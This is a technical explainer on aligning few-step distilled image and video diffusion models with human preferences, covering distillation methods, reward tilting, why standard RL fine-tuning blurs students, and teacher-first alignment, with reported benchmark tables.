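# Aligning Few-Step Distilled Image and Video Generators with Human Preferences at Unchanged Inference Speed

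## How few-step generators are made and what preference alignment asks of them

Diffusion models and the closely related flow models are the dominant way to generate images and videos from text prompts. They start from random noise and run a large neural network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. A few-step generator does the same job in one to four runs. Engineers usually make one by distillation, in which they train a second network, the student, to reach results similar to those of a finished slow model, the teacher, in far fewer runs. Preference alignment is separate training that uses people's choices between outputs to push a generator toward the kind they prefer. For a few-step student, alignment should improve the outputs without changing how long each one takes to generate.

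### From noise to image

Training starts by spoiling good images. Take an image x_0, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε

The number t is the noise level, with the clean image at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. As t rises, this mixture moves in a straight line with velocity ε − x_0, and the network learns to predict that velocity from the mixture, the noise level and the prompt. Many pairs of image and noise can produce the same mixture, so the best prediction is the expected velocity over all of them, called the instantaneous velocity, v(x_t, t). Older diffusion models instead predict the noise or the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images and points toward more probable ones. A fixed formula converts velocity to score and back, so what follows applies whichever of them a network predicts.

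To generate, the sampler draws pure noise and follows the velocity backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. The simplest rule is the Euler step,

x_t' = x_t − (t − t') v(x_t, t), with t' < t,

and each step costs one network evaluation (NFE), a single forward pass of the generator. If the path were straight, one step would do. It is not straight, even though every training pair moves along a straight line, because the expectation over many crossing lines bends. Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, stress that the bend belongs to the true velocity field and is no mere artefact of an imperfect network, so a better teacher does not cure it. A long step along the tangent simply leaves the curve.

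This is why sampling takes dozens of evaluations. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, a survey by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that the original diffusion sampler took 1,000 steps and that better numerical solvers reduced this to tens. Below ten steps, standard solvers visibly degrade the image. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical budget at 32 or 64 steps.

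Guidance then doubles the bill. Left to itself, a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely, and the standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they hid the condition (a class label in their case, a prompt in today's systems) from the network in a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to predict both with it and without it. During sampling they pushed the first prediction away from the second:

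ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(x_t, c) − w ε(x_t)

Here c is the condition, w is the guidance strength, and w = 0 turns guidance off. With guidance, each step needs two forward passes, so a 50-step sampler makes 100 evaluations.

Guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety. Ho and Salimans measured both effects on small ImageNet pictures with two scores. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better, and it gets worse when variety disappears. The Inception score is higher when a classifier recognises the images with confidence. Raising the guidance strength w from 0.1 to 4 improved the Inception score from 66 to 260 but worsened the FID from 1.55 to 26. On larger pictures, their model at 256 steps had a better FID than a model that used a separate classifier for guidance (2.43 against 2.97), but each of those steps required two passes of the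 network. At 128 steps, which they considered the fair comparison on speed, their model did worse than the other one.

### What the student learns

*1.x-Distill* (2026) divides distillation methods into those that teach the student to reproduce the teacher's path from noise to image and those that only match the overall distribution of the student's outputs to the target distribution. The division matters for alignment, which has to work with whatever quantity the student learned to predict.

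The most direct path-based method runs the teacher through all its steps and trains the student to reach the same endpoint in one. Every training target therefore requires a full teacher run. In progressive distillation, each target requires only two teacher steps. The student learns to cover both in one step, then becomes the teacher for the next round, so four rounds reduce a 64-step model to 4 steps. However, the training pipeline is long, and errors accumulate from round to round.

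Consistency distillation drops the rounds and trains the student to learn a function f(x_t, t) that maps any point on a path to the clean image at its end. Each training step takes a noisy point, uses the teacher's solver to move it a small step along the path, and penalises the student if the outputs for the two points differ. A slowly updated copy of the student computes the output for the cleaner point, and no gradient flows through that copy. A constant function would also satisfy this rule, so the architecture forces f to return its input unchanged at the clean end, and correct outputs spread backwards from there toward pure noise during training. Later variants, which Mao and colleagues catalogue, cut the path into segments or let the student jump to any earlier noise level.

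If a student trained with a squared-error loss cannot match its target exactly, it will produce something like the mean of the plausible answers, and the mean of several sharp images is blurry. *NitroFusion* (2024) gives this blur as the reason for using adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the student's outputs from real images or from the teacher's, and the student learns to fool it. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) combined an adversarial loss with a signal from the teacher, and its student outperformed SDXL, a widely used model, using four steps instead of SDXL's 50. A few months later, *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) moved the discriminator into the compressed latent space where these models work and produced SD3-Turbo, a four-step student that matches the image quality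 of Stable Diffusion 3.

Adversarial training produces sharp outputs, but it can be unstable and tends to reduce diversity. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) explains that an adversarial loss alone does not make the student follow the teacher's path, so the student may not cover everything the teacher can generate.

Distribution matching distillation (DMD) is the method that alignment work on few-step models builds on most often. It tries to minimise the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the student's output distribution to the teacher's. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another; "reverse" means that the average runs over the student's samples. Because the two distributions may barely overlap at first, DMD adds noise to the student's outputs and compares the noisy versions. Up to a positive weight w_t, the gradient for the student's parameters θ is

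∇L = E[ w_t ( s_fake(x_t, t) − s_teacher(x_t, t) ) ∂x_t/∂θ ]

The teacher supplies s_teacher. The score of the student's own distribution is intractable, so an auxiliary network, the fake score, estimates it by ordinary diffusion training on the student's latest samples. Training alternates between updating the fake score and updating the student, because each student update changes the distribution whose score must be estimated.

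For example, suppose the teacher produces numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and the student from one centred on 1, both with unit variance. The teacher's score at x is −x and the student's is −(x − 1), so the student's score minus the teacher's is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent moves against this difference, lowering every sample until the two curves coincide, when the difference is zero and learning stops. Some papers write the same gradient with velocities, which reverses the order of the terms, as in Lin and colleagues' derivation of s_fake − s_teacher = ((1 − t)/t)(v_teacher − v_fake).

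A student with several steps usually samples a little differently from its teacher. At each step it predicts the clean image, then adds fresh noise at a lower level before the next prediction. This adds randomness at every step except the last, whereas the Euler sampler adds none after the initial noise draw. After training, the teacher and the fake score are discarded, and only the generator is used for inference (*Spectral Amplitude Purification in Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation*, 2026).

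Reverse KL penalizes the student for generating images the teacher would not, but hardly penalizes it for leaving out images the teacher would generate. *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (Liu, Yan et al., 2026) links this known bias to the over-smoothed images that such students often produce, and to the practice of adding discriminators or reward models to repair them.

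The same paper splits the DMD loss into two parts. One pushes the student along the difference between the teacher's predictions with and without the prompt, which makes guidance a training signal. The other does the distribution matching itself. When Liu and colleagues trained students with the matching part alone, the images closely resembled the teacher's unguided output. Guidance therefore enters the student's weights during distillation, so a few-step student normally needs only one pass per step. Replacing 50 guided steps with four unguided ones cuts evaluations from 100 to 4, a factor of 25, while the number of steps falls by a factor of only 12.5.

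### Average velocity

Path-based students can also learn a quantity that makes the long jump exact. If the instantaneous velocity at the start of a long step is a poor guide to where the step should end, the network could predict the mean velocity over the whole step. Geng and colleagues define this average velocity between noise levels r and t as

u(x_t, r, t) = 1/(t − r) · ∫ v(x_τ, τ) dτ, with τ running from r to t,

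and sample with x_r = x_t − (t − r) u(x_t, r, t). That formula contains no approximation. With a perfect u, one evaluation from t = 1 to r = 0 gives the finished image.

Suppose the velocity along a path is 2t. The true displacement between t = 1 and t = 0 is 1. An Euler step over this interval uses the velocity at t = 1, which is 2, and moves twice as far as it should. A step that uses the average velocity, which is 1, moves the correct distance.

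Computing the integral for every training example would be far too expensive. Geng and colleagues avoid it by multiplying the definition by (t − r) and differentiating with respect to t, which leaves what they call the MeanFlow identity:

u = v − (t − r) du/dt

In the example, the average velocity from 0 to t is t and its derivative is 1, so the right-hand side is 2t − t · 1 = t, as it should be. The right-hand side contains only the instantaneous velocity and a derivative of the network, which standard software computes in one extra pass, so it can serve as a training target. Their MeanFlow model learned this way from data, without a teacher, and reached an FID of 3.43 on 256 × 256 ImageNet pictures with one evaluation. They also built guidance into the training velocity, so it does not double the computation. Lin and colleagues show the distillation version, in which a frozen teacher supplies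 v.

The two velocities are equal when r equals t, but they can differ greatly over a long interval on a curved path. Most methods for training diffusion models on rewards assume the instantaneous velocity, and this mismatch is one reason ordinary preference training damages students.

### Preferences as numbers

Preference data usually come as pairs. A person sees two images for the same prompt c and picks one, the winner x_w, over the other, the loser x_l. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns such choices into scores by assuming that each image has a reward r and that the gap between rewards sets the odds:

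P(x_w beats x_l | c) = σ( r(c, x_w) − r(c, x_l) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A reward model is a network that learns r by maximising the probability of the choices people made. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that only differences in reward matter, since adding 5 to the reward of every image for a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A raw reward therefore means little by itself, and a gain of 0.5 on one scorer can't be compared with a gain of 0.5 on another.

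The scorers and benchmarks below recur throughout the literature on few-step alignment. CLIP, a model that appears in the table, places images and captions in a shared space where matching pairs lie close together.

| Name | What it measures |
|---|---|
| PickScore | Predicted human choice, learned from picks that users of a public image-generation app made between two images |
| HPS | "Human Preference Score": predicted human choice, learned from large sets of comparisons; several versions exist, up to HPSv3 |
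| ImageReward | Predicted human ranking, learned from annotators who ordered several images for one prompt |
| CLIPScore | Closeness of image and prompt in CLIP's shared space; uses no preference data |
| GenEval | Share of short prompts for which an object detector finds the right objects, counts, colours and positions |
| GenEval2 | A harder successor to GenEval, with more objects, attributes and relations in each prompt |
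| DPG-Bench | How many details of a long, dense prompt a question-answering model finds in the image |
| VBench | Separate scores for video, such as flicker, smoothness of motion, consistency of the subject and fit to the prompt |

The first three are meant to predict human taste. The others mostly check whether the image or video contains what the prompt describes, though VBench also rates visual quality. Any of them can serve as the training reward, if the method can handle it, or as a held-out metric, which is a score not used in training. A held-out metric is the usual way to detect reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without the improvement the reward was meant to measure.

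### The target of alignment

If the reward were perfect, one could simply maximise it. Since it is only a proxy, the standard objective adds a leash. For each prompt, find the distribution p that maximises

E_p[ r(x) ] − β · KL( p ‖ p_ref )

where p_ref is the generator before alignment and β sets how much a departure from it costs. The best p has a closed form, the tilted distribution:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

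Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing out the KL term and gathering everything under one logarithm turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when p equals p*.

Suppose a generator can draw only two pictures for a prompt. The first has probability 0.8 and reward 0, the second has probability 0.2 and reward 1, and β = 1. The tilt multiplies 0.8 by e^0 = 1 and 0.2 by e^1 ≈ 2.72, which gives 0.80 and about 0.54. Dividing by their sum, 1.34, gives probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40. The second picture is now twice as likely as before, but still less likely than the first. The objective is 0.20 for the original distribution and about 0.30 for the tilted one. Always drawing the second picture would earn a reward of 1 but incur a KL penalty of 1.61, for a total of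 −0.61.

| β | Probability of the picture with reward 0 | Probability of the picture with reward 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

A large β barely changes the generator, while a small one concentrates it almost entirely on the highest-scoring output. Lai and colleagues warn that a small β can cause lost diversity, unstable training and reward hacking. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so the same β can constrain the generator tightly under one reward function and loosely under another. Notation also varies between papers. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses α instead of β. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by β, so its β is the inverse of the one here and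 a large value means strong tilting.

Guidance is closely related to this formula. In its idealised form, it reweights the model's distribution by p(c | x)^w, where p(c | x) is the probability a classifier would assign to the prompt c given the image x. This is a tilt with log p(c | x) as the reward and β = 1/w, and it also trades variety for score. The match is loose in practice because, as Ho and Salimans note, the two predictions of a real network need not correspond to any actual classifier.

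An image with probability zero under p_ref keeps probability zero after tilting, whatever its reward. If a student has lost the ability to produce some kind of composition during distillation, tilting the student's distribution cannot restore it, but tilting the teacher's might. The choice of p_ref therefore matters. The formula also defines the tilted distribution without giving a way to reach it. Z is a sum over all possible images, and even the probability that a diffusion model assigns to one finished image takes a lot of computation to calculate. Every practical method works around these two obstacles in some way.

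### The inference path

Keeping inference speed unchanged requires defining the inference path, which is everything that runs to produce one sample: the network and its size, the number of steps and their placement on the noise scale, any guidance, and any added module or search. Compute is usually measured in network evaluations, but this count leaves out the text encoder and the decoder that turns latents into pixels. These two account for a larger share of the total compute in a student than in its teacher, because the student uses less compute for denoising.

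Some interventions change only the weights. After training, the same network runs the same steps with different numbers, so the time per image cannot change. Full fine-tuning works like this, and so do LoRA adapters once merged. A LoRA adapter leaves a large weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Merging adds BA to W after training. The sum has the same shape as W, so the adapter adds no computation at inference. LoRA can be used for distillation as well as alignment. For example, LCM-LoRA, one of the methods in the survey by Mao and colleagues, adapts the denoiser for few-step sampling with low-rank updates.

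Other interventions add a small, fixed amount of time to every sample. Examples are a LoRA adapter left unmerged so that it can be switched on and off, and a small network that adjusts the starting noise once before the generator runs. The same addition slows a student proportionally more than its teacher. A module that takes half as long as one evaluation adds 0.5% to the runtime of a teacher that makes 100 evaluations, 12.5% to that of a four-step student and 50% to that of a one-step student.

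The remaining interventions run a new search for every sample. The simplest, best-of-N, draws N images, scores them all and keeps the best. Uehara and colleagues also describe methods that steer or prune the candidates partway through generation, and they show that rewards rise with compute. These methods are easy to set up and don't require training the generator, though one can later distil the search results into its weights. But as long as the search runs at inference, it uses up the compute that distillation saved. Best-of-8 with a four-step student takes 32 generator evaluations and eight calls to the reward model. The same 32 evaluations would be enough to run the original teacher, with guidance, for 16 steps.

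## Why ordinary preference training damages a few-step model

Changing only a student's weights doesn't affect its speed, but preference-training methods that work on many-step models often make the student's images worse. The standard methods rely on properties of the teacher that distillation removes. They use losses that are minimized by an average, they require the model to predict an instantaneous velocity, they need a probability for each sampling step, and they keep the model close to its starting point on the assumption that it is good. Any one of these can cause damage alone, though several usually act together on a real model.

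### Denoising losses teach averages

Calculating the probability of a finished image takes so much computation that many preference methods use the denoising error instead, treating a low error as a sign of high probability. Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), which Lin and colleagues analyse, multiplies this error by the sample's advantage, which is its reward relative to other samples for the same prompt. Training then lowers the error on good samples and raises it on bad ones. *TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that most methods for rewards without a usable gradient essentially use weighted denoising losses of this kind.

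As in distillation, a squared-error loss favours the mean of the plausible answers, and a picture with a single pixel shows what that does here. Let the clean value x be +1 (white) or −1 (black) with equal chance, and let x_t = (1 − t)x + tε as before. By Bayes' rule the odds of white against black are exp(2(1 − t)x_t/t²), so the best prediction is

E[x | x_t] = tanh( (1 − t) x_t / t² )

At t = 1, this value is 0 for any noise, which is a mid-grey that no real picture in this example contains. At t = 0.5 with x_t = 0.5, it is about 0.76, most of the way from mid-grey to white.

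The useless first prediction does little harm to a many-step sampler because the sampler takes only a small step based on it. The samplers in the table start from a noise value of 0.8 and take equal Euler steps, using the best possible prediction at each step.

| Steps | Predictions along the way | Final pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 (grey) |
| 2 | 0, 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0, 0.26, 0.75, 1.00 | 1.00 (white) |

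One pixel has a single thing to settle, so four steps are plenty. A real image has far more.

A distilled one-step student has learned to map noise directly to the end of the path. For this pixel, every positive noise value leads to white (+1) and every negative one to black (−1), so the student outputs +1 when given 0.8. In the denoising loss at t = 1, however, the noise carries no information about the clean pixel, and the target is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The student's squared error is therefore 0 or 4, with an average of 2, while a student that always output grey (0) would have an error of 1. Training can therefore lower the loss by undoing the mapping learned in distillation. Adding preference weights doesn't fix this. If white samples count four times as much as black ones, the output that minimizes the loss moves from 0 to 0.6, which is still grey, only lighter.

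*Tuning Timestep-Distilled Diffusion Model Using Pairwise Sample Optimization* (Miao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports this damage in distilled versions of SDXL, whose outputs became blurry and degraded when tuned with the plain diffusion loss. The paper gives no blur score, but the effect is visible in side-by-side images for prompts as different as a pirate ship, a street mural and a rabbit. Its remedy is to train on pairs of samples. Luo and colleagues found the same blurriness when they added a standard reinforcement learning loss directly to a few-step student, and they avoid it by learning a separate, differentiable reward.

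Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, trace the blur to the steepness of the student's mapping. In the one-pixel case, moving the noise from −0.01 to +0.01 flips the output from black to white. They estimated this steepness for a latent consistency model, a student trained by consistency distillation in latent space, and found that it grows with the noise level of the input, whether they measured the image or an image-quality score. A many-step sampler divides the steepness among its steps, so each step is fairly gentle. A student has to make the whole jump in one or two evaluations, which an ordinary denoising loss does not account for.

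### An average velocity where the method expects an instantaneous one

DiffusionNFT (the letters stand for negative-aware fine-tuning) is a popular way to train many-step models on scores. It draws several images for a prompt, gives each a score between 0 and 1, and interprets the score as the probability that the image is good. The current model's velocity is then a mixture of two others, one belonging to a model that generates only the good samples and one to a model that generates only the bad:

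v_old = α v_good + (1 − α) v_bad

Here α is the expected score of the clean images that could have produced x_t. Training moves the network's predicted velocity from the mixture toward v_good. The equation holds because an instantaneous velocity is an expectation, and expectations mix linearly.

Average velocities don't generally mix this way. Suppose white (1) is good and black (−1) is bad, and a pixel has noise 0.8 at t = 1, where α = 0.5. The instantaneous velocity is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for a white-only model and 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 for a black-only model. Their equal mixture is 0.8, which matches the original model's instantaneous velocity. The two specialised models' average velocities over the whole path are also −0.2 and 1.8, so their mixture is again 0.8. But the original student takes this noise value all the way to white, so its average velocity is −0.2. The equation therefore doesn't hold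 for average velocities, and the proof that training improves the reward no longer applies.

The two velocities have opposite signs here. A loss that pulls the student's output from −0.2 up to 0.8 changes its single step from 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 to 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, the same grey as before. In this example, the mismatch of velocities and the averaging of the loss therefore cause the same damage, but they can be repaired in different ways. If the student's average velocity is first converted into an instantaneous one through the MeanFlow identity, an average is the correct target for the loss, and the student can still sample with its long jumps. *MeanFlowNFT* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for DiffusionNFT.

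A simpler approach is to train the student only on intervals of zero length, where the two velocities coincide and no conversion is necessary. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the reward rose briefly and then collapsed, because nothing in the training maintained the long jumps that the sampler uses. They also note that the problem extends beyond students that predict an average velocity. A DMD student learns by matching distributions, so its output need not be the expected velocity at a point, and DiffusionNFT's guarantee doesn't cover it either.

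### Steps without a likelihood

Policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning draw samples, score them and update the weights along r(x) ∇ log p(x), which makes high-scoring samples more probable. They don't need the reward's gradient, but they do need log p. This is manageable if the sampler adds Gaussian noise at every step. Each step from x_t to x_r then has log-probability −‖x_r − μ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where μ is the step's mean, and these log-probabilities add up along the path.

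Without the noise, a step has no probability density to differentiate. If a weight update moves the mean of one step by 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the step that the old model took at its mean keeps 99.5% of its density. If σ = 0.001, its density falls by a factor of e^50. At σ = 0, the updated model cannot take that step.

Jia and colleagues conclude that a policy-gradient objective reaches only the first half of the sampling process in a two-step latent consistency model, because the model adds noise only once, between its two steps, and the second step is deterministic. Miao and colleagues leave the last step out of training for the same reason. Omitting one step matters little for a 50-step sampler, but it removes the training signal for a quarter of a four-step student's steps and leaves a one-step student with no noisy step to learn from.

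Jia and colleagues describe two more problems. With the starting noise fixed, a single injection of fresh noise produces little variety, so training has few alternatives to compare. And because the mapping is so steep, small differences in that noise change the reward a lot, which makes the gradient estimate unreliable. The lack of variety matters less for methods that score only finished images. Most of the trainers Lin and colleagues built sample deterministically and get variety from a new starting noise for each image.

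FlowGRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method for flow models, restores the missing noise by turning the deterministic sampler into a stochastic one that, in theory, has the same distribution at every noise level. The conversion uses the score, which for the straight-line mixture equals −(x_t + (1 − t)v)/t, where v is the instantaneous velocity. For the pixel at t = 0.5 and x_t = 0.5, the velocity is −0.52 and the score is −0.48. The student's average velocity from that point to white is −1, and using it as v gives a score of 0, as if the point were already at a peak of the density. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that substituting the average velocity for the instantaneous one has no solid theoretical basis.

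The KL penalty that keeps an aligned model near its starting point runs into a similar obstacle. It compares the densities of the tuned and the original generator. A one-step generator turns noise into an output, x = g(ε), and if g is invertible the density of the output is

p(x) = p_noise(ε) / |det J(ε)|

where J, the Jacobian, holds the derivative of every output number with respect to every input number. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, point out that such determinants are often impossible to compute for high-dimensional data. To give a sense of scale, the video latents in Lin and colleagues' experiments contain about 2.1 million numbers, so J would have some 4.4 trillion entries.

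Sometimes the KL divergence is useless even in principle. The one-pixel student produces only +1 and −1. If tuning changes the 1 to 0.99, the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original is infinite, although nobody could see the difference. Eyring and colleagues warn that a poor estimate of the KL penalty can lead to reward hacking, and they put the constraint on the starting noise, where it is easy to compute.

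Many trainers penalise something other than the KL divergence. Lin and colleagues use the squared difference between the velocities of the tuned and the initial student at the same point, with a small weight of 10⁻⁴. This takes little compute, but it measures change at individual points rather than in the output distribution. Suppose a one-pixel student originally sends positive noise to white and negative noise to black, and tuning swaps the two. The output distribution is unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero, but every output has flipped and a point-by-point penalty would be at its maximum. Luo and colleagues make this objection to the KL term in standard diffusion training, which they consider needlessly strict because it ties each point on the path to the original model.

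### A poor anchor

Even if the KL divergence were computed exactly, penalizing it would keep the tuned model close to a student that may already have lost some of the teacher's variety, and so would tend to preserve that loss. Tilting the student's distribution toward higher reward cannot restore outputs the student no longer produces, and it does little for those that have become rare. Suppose people like a certain composition, its reward is 2 points above the alternatives, and β = 1. If the teacher draws it 20% of the time, the optimal tuned model anchored to the teacher draws it 65% of the time. If the student draws it only 0.1% of the time, the optimal tuned model anchored to the student draws it 0.7% of the time.

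Training on the student's own samples makes this worse, because only compositions that the student generates can be scored. Lin and colleagues draw 24 images per prompt in each round. A composition that appears in 20% of samples will show up at least once in 99.5% of rounds, while one that appears in 0.1% of samples will show up in about one round in 40.

*Guiding Distribution Matching Distillation with Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares image features from a teacher, its DMD student and a student trained on DMD and reward together. The teacher's outputs are the most diverse, though some are distorted, and the paper describes mode collapse as inherent in plain DMD. Adding the reward pulled outliers toward the centre of each cluster, which removed distorted images but also narrowed the range further. A feature plot of a few clusters is weak evidence for how often preferred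 compositions vanish, so lost variety has less direct support as a cause of damage than the blur or the missing likelihood. It is one reason to anchor the student to the teacher, as *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does by keeping the DMD loss on while it maximises the reward.

### How bad the damage is

Lin and colleagues ran the most direct test. They distilled Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium into a four-step student with AnyFlow, a method that produces average-velocity models, and started every run from that one checkpoint. The reward was the sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. In the unadapted runs they used each original objective as it stood and fed it the student's average velocity wherever it called for an instantaneous one. The adapted runs first recovered the instantaneous velocity. The remaining settings were the same. These are the results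 after 400 rounds, with HPSv3 held out of training:

| Run | Training reward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 1.450 | 10.30 |
| FlowGRPO, unadapted | 1.438 | 9.62 |
| FlowGRPO, adapted | 1.461 | 11.58 |
| DiffusionNFT, unadapted | 1.440 | 11.79 |
| DiffusionNFT, adapted | 1.509 | 13.23 |

Unadapted FlowGRPO made the student worse on both the reward it was trained on and the held-out score. Unadapted DiffusionNFT slightly lowered the reward it was trained to raise, but it raised HPSv3 by about 1.5 points and ImageReward from 1.11 to 1.32. The adapted version of DiffusionNFT did better still. The damage therefore varies with the objective, and ordinary preference training does not always ruin a few-step model.

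One likely reason the result was mild is that the interval had zero length in half of each batch, so the substitution was harmless for those examples.

The gaps in HPSv3 scores are fairly large, but each row is a single run, and HPSv3 is closely related to HPSv2, which was part of the reward. On GenEval2, which checks the contents of the image, the best adapted checkpoint beat the best unadapted one for FlowGRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT. The DiffusionNFT scores, 0.411 and 0.399, are too close to distinguish on a benchmark that Lin and colleagues consider accurate to about 0.03.

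The damage also varies with the student. Huang and colleagues applied unadapted DiffusionNFT to three four-step students of the same base model. CDM in the table is a continuous-time form of distribution matching.

| Student | HPSv3 before | HPSv3 after | GenEval2 before | GenEval2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDM | 12.52 | −3.28 | 0.202 | 0.210 |
| DMD | 11.72 | 9.70 | 0.204 | 0.225 |
| AnyFlow | 12.07 | 12.14 | 0.190 | 0.234 |

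Under ordinary DiffusionNFT training, the CDM student diverged within 400 steps and the DMD student lost two points. The AnyFlow student's score did not change, while the adapted method brought it to 13.88. The ordinary objective does work on the kind of model it was built for. It raised the undistilled base model's HPSv3 score from 3.46 to 13.60, with 40-step sampling and no guidance.

The same pairing, AnyFlow with unadapted DiffusionNFT, gained about 1.5 points of HPSv3 in Lin and colleagues' experiment and less than 0.1 in this one. Neither paper isolates the cause, and the starting scores also differ, so only changes within each paper are comparable. GenEval2, which measures whether the right objects are in the picture, rose for all three of Huang and colleagues' students. That includes the student whose HPSv3 score collapsed, so its run would have looked like a small success on GenEval2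 alone.

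## Aligning the teacher first and distilling afterwards

Ordinary preference training works on many-step models, so developers can get an aligned student by tuning the teacher with any standard method and then distilling it as usual. The teacher predicts an instantaneous velocity, takes many small steps and can add noise at each of them, so the blur, the velocity mismatch and the missing likelihoods do not arise. The student has the same network and number of steps as it would have without alignment, so it runs at the same speed.

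### How the preference reaches the student

In DMD, the only change is to the teacher's score. Suppose alignment worked perfectly and the teacher now generates the tilted distribution, p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z. After adding noise to its outputs, the score becomes

s_aligned(x_t, t) = s_ref(x_t, t) + ∇ log E[ exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t ]

where the expectation runs over the clean images from which the original teacher could have reached x_t. The extra term points toward noisy images that are likely to end in a high reward. It is already in the aligned teacher's weights, so distillation requires no reward model, reward gradient or preference data.

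This also limits what the student can learn. For example, if the teacher produces numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 with unit variance, and the reward is the number itself, with β = 1, then the tilted distribution is the same curve centred on 1. A student whose distribution starts centred on 0 shifts to 1 and stops, because its score then equals the aligned teacher's. Numbers around 2 would get a higher reward, but the reward no longer appears in the loss.

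Other distillation methods pass the preference on through the teacher's paths or the images it generates. An early example is latent adversarial distillation, the method behind SD3-Turbo. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* first tunes the teacher with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected images without a separate reward model. This tuning adds LoRA matrices of rank 256 to every linear layer and trains them for 3,000 iterations. The tuned model then initializes the student, provides the discriminator's features and generates the training images.

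After distillation, the developers also added the same DPO matrices to the student, which improved it further. In a human study at a single step, this student won 56% of comparisons with a student made without DPO, a reward gap of only 0.24 under the Bradley–Terry model. This result combines two effects, because the winning student had received the preference update both through its teacher and directly. The benefit looked larger at four steps, but the evidence is a set of sample images in which the reapplied matrices added detail, removed duplicate car wheels and improved hands.

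Latent adversarial distillation later produced FLUX Schnell, another few-step image model. Its developers have not disclosed the teacher or the full recipe, according to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the teacher was aligned first.

### Transplanting an acceleration adapter

If someone has already distilled the base model and published the change as a LoRA adapter, a user can add that adapter to an aligned version of the same model instead of running a new distillation. The merged weights are W + ΔW_align + ΔW_fast, where W is the base model's weights and the two updates were trained separately. Merging takes almost no compute, and the resulting model runs at the distilled student's speed.

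The weakness is that the acceleration adapter learned to correct the original model's paths. On the earlier path with velocity 2t, the starting velocity is 2 and the average is 1, so a single full step needs a correction of −1. If alignment changes the velocity to 3t, the starting velocity is 3 and the average is 1.5. The old correction lowers 3 only to 2, so the step goes a third too far. Real adapters change weights instead of adding a constant to the output, which makes their errors harder to predict.

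Miao and colleagues tested the shortcut on SDXL with an adapter from DMD2, an improved version of DMD. These are their results on the test prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a public preference dataset. The aesthetic score is a network's rating of how attractive an image looks.

| Model | Steps | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 50 | 22.30 | 0.856 | 6.06 |
| SDXL-DPO | 50 | 22.60 | 1.008 | 6.04 |
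| SDXL-DMD2 | 4 | 22.35 | 0.936 | 5.94 |
| SDXL-DPO with DMD2 adapter | 4 | 22.20 | 0.929 | 5.76 |

DPO raised the many-step model's PickScore by 0.30, but the transplanted version scored 0.15 below the student that had no preference training. On a second set of prompts, PickScore fell from 22.99 to 22.76, while CLIPScore rose slightly. The table has no row for plain SDXL with the same adapter, so some of the drop may come from the adapter rather than the transplant. Miao and colleagues conclude that a well-aligned student would have to be newly distilled from SDXL-DPO.

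Adapters may combine better when developers plan to combine them. LongCat-Video, a video model with about 13 billion parameters, uses LoRA adapters for both its reward update and its acceleration update so that they can be stacked. According to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), the accelerated model matches in 16 steps the quality that otherwise takes more than 50, and the time to generate a 93-frame clip at 480p on one GPU fell from 341.5 to 61.3 seconds. The evaluations compare LongCat-Video with other companies' models, so they don't show how much of the effect of reward training remains in the fast version.

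### What distillation loses

Fully distilling the aligned teacher works better than the transplant but still loses some of the gain. *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* compares three ways of training Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Its method, DMDR, trains the student on distillation and reward together. The times are for generating training samples at a batch size of 16 on an H100 GPU.

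| Training | HPS | DPG-Bench | Sampling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-step reinforcement learning, no distillation | 31.06 | 86.43 | 9.24–10.57 s |
| The same, followed by distillation | 30.42 | 85.92 | not given |
| Few-step joint training (DMDR) | 31.42 | 86.08 | 0.43–1.21 s |

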